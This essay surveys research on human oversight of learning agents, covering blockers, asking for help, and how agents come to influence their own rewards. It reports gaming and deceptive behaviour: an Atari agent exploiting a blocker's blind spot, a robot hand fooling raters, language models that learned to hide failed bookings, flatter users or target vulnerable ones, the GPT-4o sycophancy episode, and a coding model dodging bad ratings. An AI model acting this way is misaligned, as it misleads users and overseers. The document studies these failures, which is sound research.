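Even a low risk adds up if the agent takes it often enough. With a 0.999 chance of safety at each step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is

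0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

For a 99% chance of getting through all 1,000, the risk at each step has to be about 1 in 100,000.

### A person blocks the dangerous actions

The most direct protection is a person who checks every action before it happens. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this on three Atari games, in each of which they declared one outcome a catastrophe. The training had three stages:

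1. A person watches the slowed-down game. If the agent chooses a catastrophic action, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. A program trains a classifier, the *blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The person leaves, the game runs at full speed, and the blocker checks every action from then on.

Two of the researchers supervised the agents for about four and a half hours. Without supervision, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

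| Game | Catastrophe | Result with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision |

When the researchers penalized catastrophes but didn't block them, the agents never stopped causing them. Even after mastering Pong, an agent attempted a catastrophic action in about 1% of episodes. The rate fell to 0.3% when the researchers stopped the agent from learning further, and to zero when they also stopped it from choosing actions at random. The likely cause is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network gradually loses what it learned about situations it no longer encounters. The blocker therefore has to stay on permanently.

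In Road Runner, the player runs away from a coyote. Dying at a particular moment lets the player repeat part of the easy first level, which can earn more points than going on to the second. An early version of the blocker stopped the agent from doing this in the usual way. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner, where the blocker didn't detect the danger. Its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without supervision.

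The researchers then found mistakes in their labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. At that rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 frames is still 0.37.

All three catastrophes were easy to prevent at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up. Saunders and colleagues deliberately left out mistakes that become fatal hundreds of frames later. A person would need a much better understanding of the game to block those.

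### Why a safer agent takes longer to supervise

Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's working time as

time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. The person therefore spent about 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

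Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples of such attempts would have taken 110 days. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player explores a building, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that supervising it would take at least a year, and conclude that their method wouldn't scale to such games.

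One of their suggestions is to let the person take a break while the agent is far from danger or in a region it already knows. The agent then has to recognise when to call the person back, and a single missed call can be fatal. This requirement is stricter than for queries meant to save effort, where missing a query only slows learning.

### Asking before stepping into the water

*Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019) describes an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar surroundings. At each step, if it has already asked f questions in similar surroundings, it asks again with probability p^f. If p is 0.5, it always asks the first time, half the time after one question, and a quarter of the time after two. If p is 0.99, it still asks 90% of the time after ten questions.

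The agent proposes two actions, and the supervisor, called the parent, picks one, accepts either or rejects both. The agent acts alone in familiar surroundings and sometimes records what it does, so that the parent can compare two recordings later. It learns its policy directly from the parent's choices by supervised learning, so it doesn't need to try a rejected action to learn its reward.

The main safety test used a small grid in which water kills the agent and the goal is on land. The table shows averages over 1,000 training runs.

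| | Deaths before learning the best policy | Questions before acting | Comparisons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | – | – |
| Comparisons only | 47 | – | 51 |
| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The most cautious agent needed about as many answers as the agent that learned only from comparisons (49 versus 51), but it died far less often because it got the answers before it moved.

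In another grid, the agent could permanently block its own way by pushing a box into a corner. Agents that had already learned from a parent in 20 or 40 similar grids needed to ask fewer questions in new ones. Frye and Feige also let the parent judge longer and longer recordings, and in a gardening task the agent eventually watered plants much faster than the parent's own strategy would have.

The parent was a program that always gave the right answer. Recognising unfamiliar surroundings was easy because the agent only had to look at the four neighbouring squares. Frye and Feige say that future tests should not assume perfect feedback.

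### Delegating until the hypotheses agree

Experiments on small grids can't show that an agent will stay safe elsewhere. Kosoy proves a guarantee for an agent that can *delegate*, which means that the supervisor chooses the next action and the agent watches. The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the supervisor behaves, and one of them is correct.
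- The supervisor never enters a trap.
- In every state, the supervisor takes a best action with at least some small probability ε.

The agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the supervisor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action can't lead to a trap under any of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the supervisor.

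Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the user's wineglasses survive stacking. If they do, stacking is best, and the user does it 20% of the time. If they don't, the user never stacks them. The robot initially gives each possibility a 50% probability and delegates to the user whenever it would otherwise stack. As soon as the user stacks a glass, the robot knows that stacking is safe and stops asking. Each time the user doesn't, the probability that stacking is safe falls, to 44% after one answer and below 1% after 21. If the robot drops hypotheses below 1%, it then gives up on stacking, so it asks at most 21 questions and never breaks a glass.

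The general proof works in the same way. The agent delegates only if its hypotheses disagree about what the supervisor might do, so each answer is expected to provide at least a certain amount of information about which one is correct. With N hypotheses, there is only a limited amount to learn, measured by ln N. If the agent drops hypotheses whose probability is below η, the expected number of questions is at most proportional to

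ln N / (ηε)

The remaining danger is that the agent drops the correct hypothesis, which has a probability of at most about ηN. A lower threshold therefore makes the agent safer but leads to more questions. If the agent has to plan 16 times as far ahead, a suitable threshold doubles the bound on the number of questions and halves the bound on the average loss per step. The bound on the share of steps with a question falls to an eighth of its previous value.

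### An agent that assumes the worst

A finite list of hypotheses is enough for the wineglasses but not for everything that could go wrong in a house. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list, which can include every environment that a computer could simulate. The agent selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these models.

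Such an agent would avoid anything new on its own, so it can also let a supervisor, whom Cohen and Hutter call a mentor, choose the action. It is more likely to defer the more reward it estimates the mentor might gain compared with its own worst case. It also defers if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

The safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as the robot flooding the kitchen. For every model of the world, the list contains a twin that makes the same predictions until the robot causes a flood, and then predicts a reward of zero forever. Until a flood happens, both fit the evidence equally well, so the twin's probability relative to the original doesn't change. If β is high enough, the twin of the true model stays among those the agent considers. Causing a flood then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks for help.

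Let w be the prior probability of the true model and c the probability of its twin relative to it. The probability that the agent ever causes the first flood is at most

(1 − β) / (cw)

With w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, keeping this below 1% requires β = 0.99999. The designer doesn't have to know about floods or describe them to the agent, as long as the event is simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

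Cohen and Hutter also prove that the probability of the agent asking for help approaches zero. As it gains experience, the predictions of all the models it considers plausible converge on what its own behaviour leads to. Its worst-case estimate then approaches the truth, and it comes to perform at least as well as the mentor, so it has little to gain by asking. It can even outperform a mentor who tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, because it learns to choose the higher reward more than half the time.

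The drawback of this protection is that the twin models penalize good new events as much as disasters. With β high enough, the robot won't use a new coffee machine until the mentor has used it. The method is also impractical for now. Cohen and Hutter concede that it can be computed only with very simple sets of models, and they can't say how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

### More mistakes, but much smaller ones

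*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees an input at each step, such as a camera image, and either acts or asks a mentor for help. The agent does not assign probabilities to different models of the world. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplying these probabilities gives the overall chance of avoiding it. The agent tries to keep this chance close to the mentor's. It never sees the probabilities, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

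The agent relies on *local generalization* to learn about inputs it hasn't asked about. This assumes that an action the mentor took for one input is almost as safe for a similar input as the mentor's own choice would be. If the two inputs are a distance d apart, reusing the action adds a risk of at most L × d, where L is a constant.

This isn't enough by itself. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. The safe action in each section is either left or right, with no pattern from one section to the next. With L = 1, a wrong action adds an average risk of only 0.0025%. But an agent that acts for a million steps and asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove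 that in the worst case, any agent whose rate of questions falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The mentor's policy must therefore follow a pattern that the agent can learn, such as "stack a glass if it is thicker than some limit". The agent knows the general form of the rule but not the limit. It then asks for two reasons:

- At random steps, it asks in order to find out which candidate rules agree with the mentor, and relies less on those that don't.
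- It asks if no earlier answer recommended the action it is about to take for a sufficiently similar input.

Random questions keep the number of wrong actions low. The similarity check limits the harm from each wrong action by keeping it close to something the mentor has done. The table shows how the bounds change when one number describes each input, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

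| Steps | Share of steps with a question | Wrong actions | Added risk per wrong action | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 billion | 3% | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 10,000 | 0.000001% | 0.01% |

For a longer run, the designer makes the similarity check stricter. The agent makes more mistakes in total, but the harm from each one shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows. The agent still asks for help less often over time, because eventually almost every new input is close to one it has already asked about.

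Filling the space takes far longer if the inputs are more complex. With ten numbers per input, the same formula gives an upper limit of questions at 72% of a million steps, and the limit takes 10⁴² steps to fall to 10%. An agent might need far fewer questions in practice. But a camera image contains many thousands of numbers, so the theorem gives a household robot no useful guarantee unless something first reduces the image to a few relevant features.

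The model also compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. If the robot has locked itself in the cellar, its next action is compared with what a mentor would do in the cellar, even if the mentor would have stayed out. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes in which actions have permanent effects and the agent never gets to start over. The agent now has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster. Its total loss and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. An early disaster would reduce its reward at every later step, so a low average loss also means that early disasters are unlikely.

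### A mentor who is safe, present and quick

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. Kosoy's requires a mentor who never enters a trap. The agent of Plaut, Zhu and Russell becomes almost as safe as its mentor, so it can still be unsafe if the mentor is. They say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there isn't one, it may be better not to build the application. This condition is reasonable but hard to check. Even the researchers who supervised Road Runner mislabelled some frames, although they had chosen what counted as a catastrophe.

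Cohen and Hutter see one advantage in having the mentor act instead of blocking the agent's actions. A person may not recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, but is unlikely to carry it out by accident. The user doesn't need to know why a certain way of loading the dishwasher would flood the kitchen, as long as they never load it that way.

The mentor also has to answer before the situation changes. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down for the person and rule out tasks that are inherently fast. For some slower tasks, they suggest blocking a doubtful action and letting the person judge it later, which works only where the agent can safely pause. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give the example of a driver who takes over from a robotic car in an emergency. In their model the answer comes within the same step, but a driver who has been reading needs time to look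 up and understand the road.

The mentor may still be needed even as the agent asks for help less often. In the table above, an agent that asks on 1% of a trillion steps has asked 10 billion questions, and any of the later ones could prevent a catastrophe.

### Recognising what is unfamiliar

An agent that doesn't notice that a situation is new won't ask about it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that their algorithm needs only a measure of how far an input is from earlier ones, which existing methods for detecting unusual inputs could provide. The measure has to reflect danger as well as appearance. If a crystal glass and a plastic one look almost the same to the robot's camera, an answer about the plastic glass will seem to apply to the crystal one. L would then have to be very large, and the bound on the risk grows in proportion to L.

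Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that if the agent can't infer the size of a risk from similar inputs, a single wrong action can be fatal, and a learnable policy doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid one. Kosoy's agents and those of Cohen and Hutter don't need to measure similarity, but they must start with the truth among their hypotheses.

The Road Runner blocker shows how a learned detector can fail. It let the agent die at the top of the screen, which looked quite different from the rest of the game. Dying in the right way earned more points, so the agent was in effect searching for situations where the blocker failed. A designer who tests a detector on only ordinary situations would miss these failures, and the agent might find them only after millions of steps.

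A person can remain as a further safeguard, as in the robot system that Lin and colleagues built. But that person has to notice the danger without being asked, as the people who supervised the Atari games did.

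## Can an agent learn to influence the person who rewards it?

The Road Runner agent found the corner of the screen where its blocker failed, because dying there earned points. A person who gives rewards also misjudges some situations, and the agent's own actions can lead to those situations.

Suppose the user says "good" (+1) when the kitchen looks tidy after the robot puts a cup away, and "bad" (−1) when they see a broken cup. The robot breaks one cup in ten, so its average reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. One day it happens to push the broken pieces behind the bin, and the user says "good". Hiding the pieces every time would raise its average to 1, so the learning algorithm makes hiding them more likely, as it does with any action that raises the reward. Never breaking a cup would also average 1, but hiding the pieces may be much easier to learn.

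The robot can learn to influence the user if its action changes the user's answer and that answer is the reward, even if it has no concept of a user or of what a user believes. This robot changes what the user sees, unlike the virtual dogs that circled for praise, which exploited rewards for steps their trainers could see.

### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports an early example from the clip-comparison experiments of Christiano and colleagues. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the raters' angle. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

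The raters knew what they wanted, and the hand didn't change that, but they couldn't see enough to judge it correctly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* states the general rule that training on evaluators' ratings can encourage bad behaviour if that behaviour can look better to them than it is. The white lines worked because somebody had noticed the trick and the missing information was easy to add. To find a broken cup behind the bin, the designer would first have to suspect that there was something to look for.

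### Choosing which supervisor to ask

An agent can also influence its reward by choosing whose judgement it gets. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse agents that learn their reward function while already trying to maximise it. They define a *learning process* as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function R, given the history h of the agent's actions and observations.

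A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. If μ stands for a possible environment, this means that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The history affects the probability of R only by showing which environment the agent is in. A process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it ends up with on average.

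In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer determines the goal. Becoming a banker is easy and earns a reward of 10 if that is the goal, while becoming a doctor earns 1 if that is the goal.

- If the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child gets 10 by asking the mother and 1 by asking the father, so it asks the mother.
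- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process isn't riggable, because the chances are even whomever the child asks. But the child can still influence it. When the parents disagree, the answer depends on whom it asked, so no fact about the world determines the right career.

Rigging can make an agent accept a loss that no goal justifies. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet the child would have earned more reward without that loss, whether as a banker or as a doctor.

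Even a process that isn't riggable can go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that tosses a coin to decide which side it plays and is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping sides. The expected reward function is the same with or without the swap, half for White and half for Black, but after swapping, the program always earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

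The researchers also used Q-learning to train agents on a small grid. Money to the north gave a banker a reward of 10, and a stethoscope to the south gave a doctor a reward of 1. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1, and the father stood closer than the mother. The researchers compared an ordinary agent with a *counterfactual* agent, which pursued whatever goal the mother would name if asked. The table shows the expected reward in each situation, assuming the mother's answer is correct.

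| The parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it counts on | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Unknown, but the same | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

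In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother for an answer it already knows, because "banker" becomes certain only when it hears her say it. In the second row, it stays away from both parents because, until it asks, each career counts as equally likely. A reward of 10 then counts as 5, which is more than the 1 it would get by asking.

These results depend on the agent evaluating an episode by the reward function it holds at the end. The counterfactual agent, which has the same information, behaves sensibly. But an agent that takes each human reward at face value, as in Q-learning with a person's "good" and "bad", has no separate representation of the right goal. If one member of a household praises a robot for using any drawer and another praises it only for using drawer 6, the robot gets the most reward by unloading the dishwasher while the lenient one is at home.

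### Users who reward the wrong answer

Language models talk with many users whose judgement they might affect, and companies can collect those users' reactions for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some of these reactions reward bad behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models, and training made responses that got a thumbs-up more likely and those that got a thumbs-down less likely.

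| Conversation | What earns good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Supporting the user's harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error, which the user can't see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the bad consequences |
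| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made most users reward good advice and a small minority reward encouragement. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them.

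A large honest majority offers little protection if the model can tell users apart. Suppose 98% of users favour good advice, 2% favour encouragement, and each user gives +1 for the response they favour and −1 for the other. Good advice for everyone averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and encouragement for everyone averages −0.96, so a model that can't tell users apart should give good advice. A model that can tell them apart gets an average of 1 by giving each group the response it rewards, and the 98% still receive good advice.

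Williams and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the harmful behaviour. They mixed in data from ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the total, which did little. They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking task, the model trained with the filter stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the judge was worse at recognising.

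Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change after training. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model on these tests. Adding safety data improved the scores, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was fixed, but the behaviour persisted in the conversations about personal problems.

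The experiments show how this kind of training responds to exploitable feedback, but they don't measure how common such feedback is. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they call the setup for advice on harmful actions unrealistic. No real person took part, partly because training a model to encourage real people's drug use would be unethical. However, the 2% result means that, for the problem to occur in practice, the simulated ratings only have to resemble those of a few real users whom the model can identify.

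### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

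The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and that it "likely" amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

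The checks before release partly shared the weakness of the training, because trials with users measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and later called this the wrong decision.

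Researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in language models comes from human ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that flawed human feedback biases the learned reward towards agreement, and reports that this bias predicts which way a model's behaviour drifts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through every saved stage of models whose training is fully open, and finds that most of it arises earlier in training, when the model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that a previous finding of sycophancy in models trained only to predict text did not replicate on OpenAI's models.

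These findings can all be right if the tendency to flatter starts early and ratings sometimes strengthen it. Flattery can also work without changing anyone's judgement, by exploiting people's existing liking for agreement, though this difference hardly matters to a user who acts on the advice.

### Models retrained on live users

Meta's experience suggests caution about using live reactions directly as rewards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers found users' reactions too noisy, so the main reward came from trained annotators, who compared how engaging the responses were. The researchers tried five kinds of user reaction and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the chat within ten minutes. They used these only to select examples for the model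 to imitate, and they call using such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users chatted. The exception was version 12, which lowered that measure by 2.9% even though the reward model for user conversations rated its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. Training had raised its scores from the reward model without making it more appealing to people. It also used far more emojis. The team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

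Live trials revealed that failure, but they couldn't have revealed successful influence over users, because engagement was also the measure of success. If a character had kept people chatting by making them feel guilty about leaving, the trial results would have shown an improvement. Detecting the influence would have required separate safety and quality checks.

Programmers have a firmer standard than chat users do, because code has to work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a maker of programming software, retrains its coding model on users' reactions as often as every five hours. In a trial, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

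The model also found two ways to avoid bad ratings. The training program at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because nobody could penalize code it hadn't written. In both cases the model avoided judgement rather than influencing it, much like the agent on the grid that stayed away from both parents. The developers responded by counting invalid commands as failures and changing the reward for edits.

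Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with because they are trying to get something done. This is plausible for faults that users notice within the hour or so it takes to collect their feedback, but real users offer less protection against a hidden fault that appears a month later.

### Rate later, rate independently, or ask more people

A person who rates the result later knows more about how it turned out. The user whose trip was never booked would change a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down after discovering this at the airport. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and plans to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

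But a late rating is harder to trace to the action that earned it, and the agent has to wait for it. The delay also has to be long enough for any harm to appear. In the experiment with advice on harmful actions, the user gave better ratings after trying the harmful action because the bad consequences hadn't arrived yet. An agent that learns from long-term ratings also has more time to influence the person. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to get worse as training over longer conversations improves, but their attempts at training over up to ten steps were too unstable to show this.

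Another remedy is to learn the reward from data that the agent can't affect, such as ratings collected before it starts. The agent can still exploit gaps in that data, as the Pong agents trained only on early comparisons did. Nie and colleagues also found that users chatted less with a model trained on conversations from its older versions than with one trained on conversations from the latest version, which had a 10.6% advantage. Newer feedback can reduce these problems, but the agent's behaviour can generally affect it.

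Armstrong and colleagues tried to design a "counterfactual agent" that has no reason to influence its reward. They compare three instructions about a reward written in an envelope. If the agent must maximize the reward written there an hour ago, it can't influence it. If the reward will be written an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If the agent must maximize the reward that people would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by forging a message, because the forgery isn't evidence of what they would have written.

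This is difficult because someone has to define that imagined situation exactly, and the agent has to work out what people would have said in it. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Supervision during training is valuable largely because people can change their minds about what they want, so a designer who prevents rigging would give up some of that value.

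Having several supervisors helps only under certain conditions. If the agent chooses whom to ask, more supervisors give it more answers to choose from. If the household tosses a coin to decide who answers, the robot can no longer pick the convenient person, though it may still avoid asking. Averaging many people's ratings removes mistakes that differ between them, but not ones they share, and none of the simulated travellers could see that the booking had failed. Averaging also doesn't protect a minority of users whom the model can recognise. Williams and colleagues consider paid raters harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the rater and can use only tricks that work on most people.

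### Are demonstrations safer?

Demonstrations should be less exposed to this kind of influence if the agent only imitates them. This is an inference from how the algorithms work, since none of these studies trained the same agent once with rewards and once with demonstrations.

A DAgger learner affects which demonstrations it gets, since the supervisor labels the states it reaches. But it only copies the labels, so reaching a state with a convenient label doesn't make the actions that led there any more likely. If a robot has hidden the pieces of a broken cup behind the bin, a user who doesn't know about them will show it how to put away the next cup instead of how to sweep up. The robot learns from that demonstration, but its training doesn't reinforce hiding the pieces.

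This protection disappears if the algorithm turns demonstrations into a reward to maximize. RLIF penalizes takeovers, so a robot can do as well by hiding its mistakes from the operator as by avoiding them. Armstrong and colleagues also mention inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. An agent that pursues this reward while still inferring it could choose to watch whichever member of the household behaves in a way that implies an easier reward to earn.

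An agent that learns by imitation also copies whatever its examples contain, including the flattery in human writing. If *Don't Blame The Preferences* is right, language models pick up much of their sycophancy while imitating text and example answers, before anyone rates or rewards their answers.

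## Why do these methods accept only rewards and demonstrations?

Nearly every supervisor so far has either judged the agent's behaviour or shown it what to do. In 2019, after listing work in which people supervise agents throughout training, Woodward and colleagues wrote that "the reward and demonstrations are the sole means of interaction". They argue that neither suits every situation, because a reward carries little information, while a demonstration takes a lot of effort and may contain more than the agent needs. For example, once a robot has learned most of its job, the user might only have to point at the right drawer.

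### Three bits for a drawer

Information theory can quantify this argument. A message that picks one of N equally likely possibilities carries log₂ N *bits*, so choosing among eight drawers takes 3 bits. The table compares three signals, assuming that a demonstration lasts 20 steps with five possible actions at each step, such as moving in one of four directions or staying still.

| Signal | Possible messages | Information |
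|---|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad" | 2 | at most 1 bit |
| Pointing at a drawer | 8 | 3 bits |
| Demonstration | 5²⁰ | at most 46 bits |

A good/bad signal carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. When the robot tries the first of eight drawers, "bad" has a probability of 7/8, so the answer carries 0.54 bits on average. Trying one drawer after another, the robot needs an average of 4.4 answers to work out where the cups go. A slider with eight levels could also carry 3 bits, but it wouldn't help much, because those bits would describe how good the chosen drawer was rather than which drawer is right.

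The demonstration reaches 46 bits only if all 95 trillion sequences of actions are equally likely, and real movements are more predictable than that. Only 3 of the bits identify the drawer. The rest describe how the arm got there, and they can be misleading. If the user steered around a dog lying on the floor, a behaviour-cloning program has no way to determine whether the detour was part of the task. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

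The other 43 bits are useful to a robot that can't yet carry a cup. Pointing is enough only if the robot can already put a cup in any drawer, recognize that the choice is between drawers and interpret the gesture. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that has the general skill and lacks only information about the user's preferences. More robots fit that description now than in 2019, because many start from a pretrained vision-language-action model.

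### Why researchers keep to two signals

One reason, according to Woodward and colleagues, is that a person and an agent need "a common prior understanding" of what each gesture or word means before they can communicate freely. The designer settles the meaning of rewards and demonstrations in advance: a higher number is better, and a demonstrated action is one the agent should take.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difference with a *translation function*, which turns what a button or sensor records into a value the agent can learn from. For a button or slider, the function can leave the value unchanged, and most work in machine learning assumes that it does. A frown or a sentence needs a statistical model, which can misinterpret it.

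This is a good reason for a designer to prefer buttons, but people may not use a button with the meaning it has in the program. People who trained Sophie used rewards to point at the next object, and people who trained virtual dogs praised or criticised the same step depending on what the dog had done before. A designer who accepts only rewards still has to work out what people mean by them, and may not realise it.

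Researchers also value simple interfaces. Metz and colleagues list ease as one of the qualities of good feedback, and consider simple signals a reasonable choice for clearly defined tasks. In the past, letting people send more kinds of messages often made an interface harder to use. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) describes earlier systems that took advice as IF-THEN rules or in a formal command language, with exact numbers for the situation. But that difficulty doesn't justify leaving out pointing, which is easier for the user than a demonstration or a series of rewards, though it takes more work from the designer.

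Two further explanations are inferences from how the field works, since these papers don't offer them as reasons for the restriction.

Rewards and actions are explicit terms in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, so it is clear how to use them when they come from a person. A person's "good" can replace the environment reward in Q-learning, and a demonstrated action can serve as a label for the policy. A pointing gesture has no such obvious use, but it can be part of the state, since the robot's camera image can include the user's hand. In Woodward and colleagues' experiments, one agent sees the other's movements in this way. However, ordinary training can teach the robot to pay attention to the hand only if following it leads to more reward.

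Proofs and simulations also need a precise rule for what the supervisor does. The DAgger bounds, for example, count how often the learner's action differs from the supervisor's. A scripted teacher needs a rule too, and Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, used a very short one. Their program compares the learner's action with that of a trained policy and signals whether to increase or decrease it. In a pole-balancing task, it responds at step t with probability

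0.6 × exp(−0.0003t)

so it comments on 60% of steps at first and half as often after about 100 seconds. The researchers admit that this is too simple to be realistic, but they find it useful for comparing methods under the same conditions. Nobody has an equally short rule for when a user would frown, point or say "the other one".

Krening objects that many learning algorithms are tested mainly with scripted teachers, which never get frustrated with the agent or confused by what it does. The convenience of scripted teachers explains why researchers like signals with a fixed meaning, but not why those signals should be rewards and demonstrations. The rule above produces neither, and Krening also wrote a scripted teacher that gives advice.

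### Does the claim fit the works it cites?

Woodward and colleagues support their claim with 14 references. They describe four as work on rewards, two as work on continuous demonstrations and eight as work on demonstrations "at the agent's discretion". Several of these descriptions don't match the works.

They list Pérez-Dattari and colleagues under rewards. But that method, D-COACH, uses no reward function at all. It shares its name with the COACH algorithm that treats rewards as advantages, which may explain the mix-up, but here the letters stand for "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans". For each part of an action, the person can signal −1 (less), +1 (more) or nothing. The program turns the signal h into a label by adding a step of fixed size e:

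label = action + h × e

Suppose the robot's arm moves sideways at a speed of 0.3, the user signals "more", and e is 0.1. The label is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and supervised learning trains the policy on it. The user doesn't have to know the right speed, only that 0.3 is too slow.

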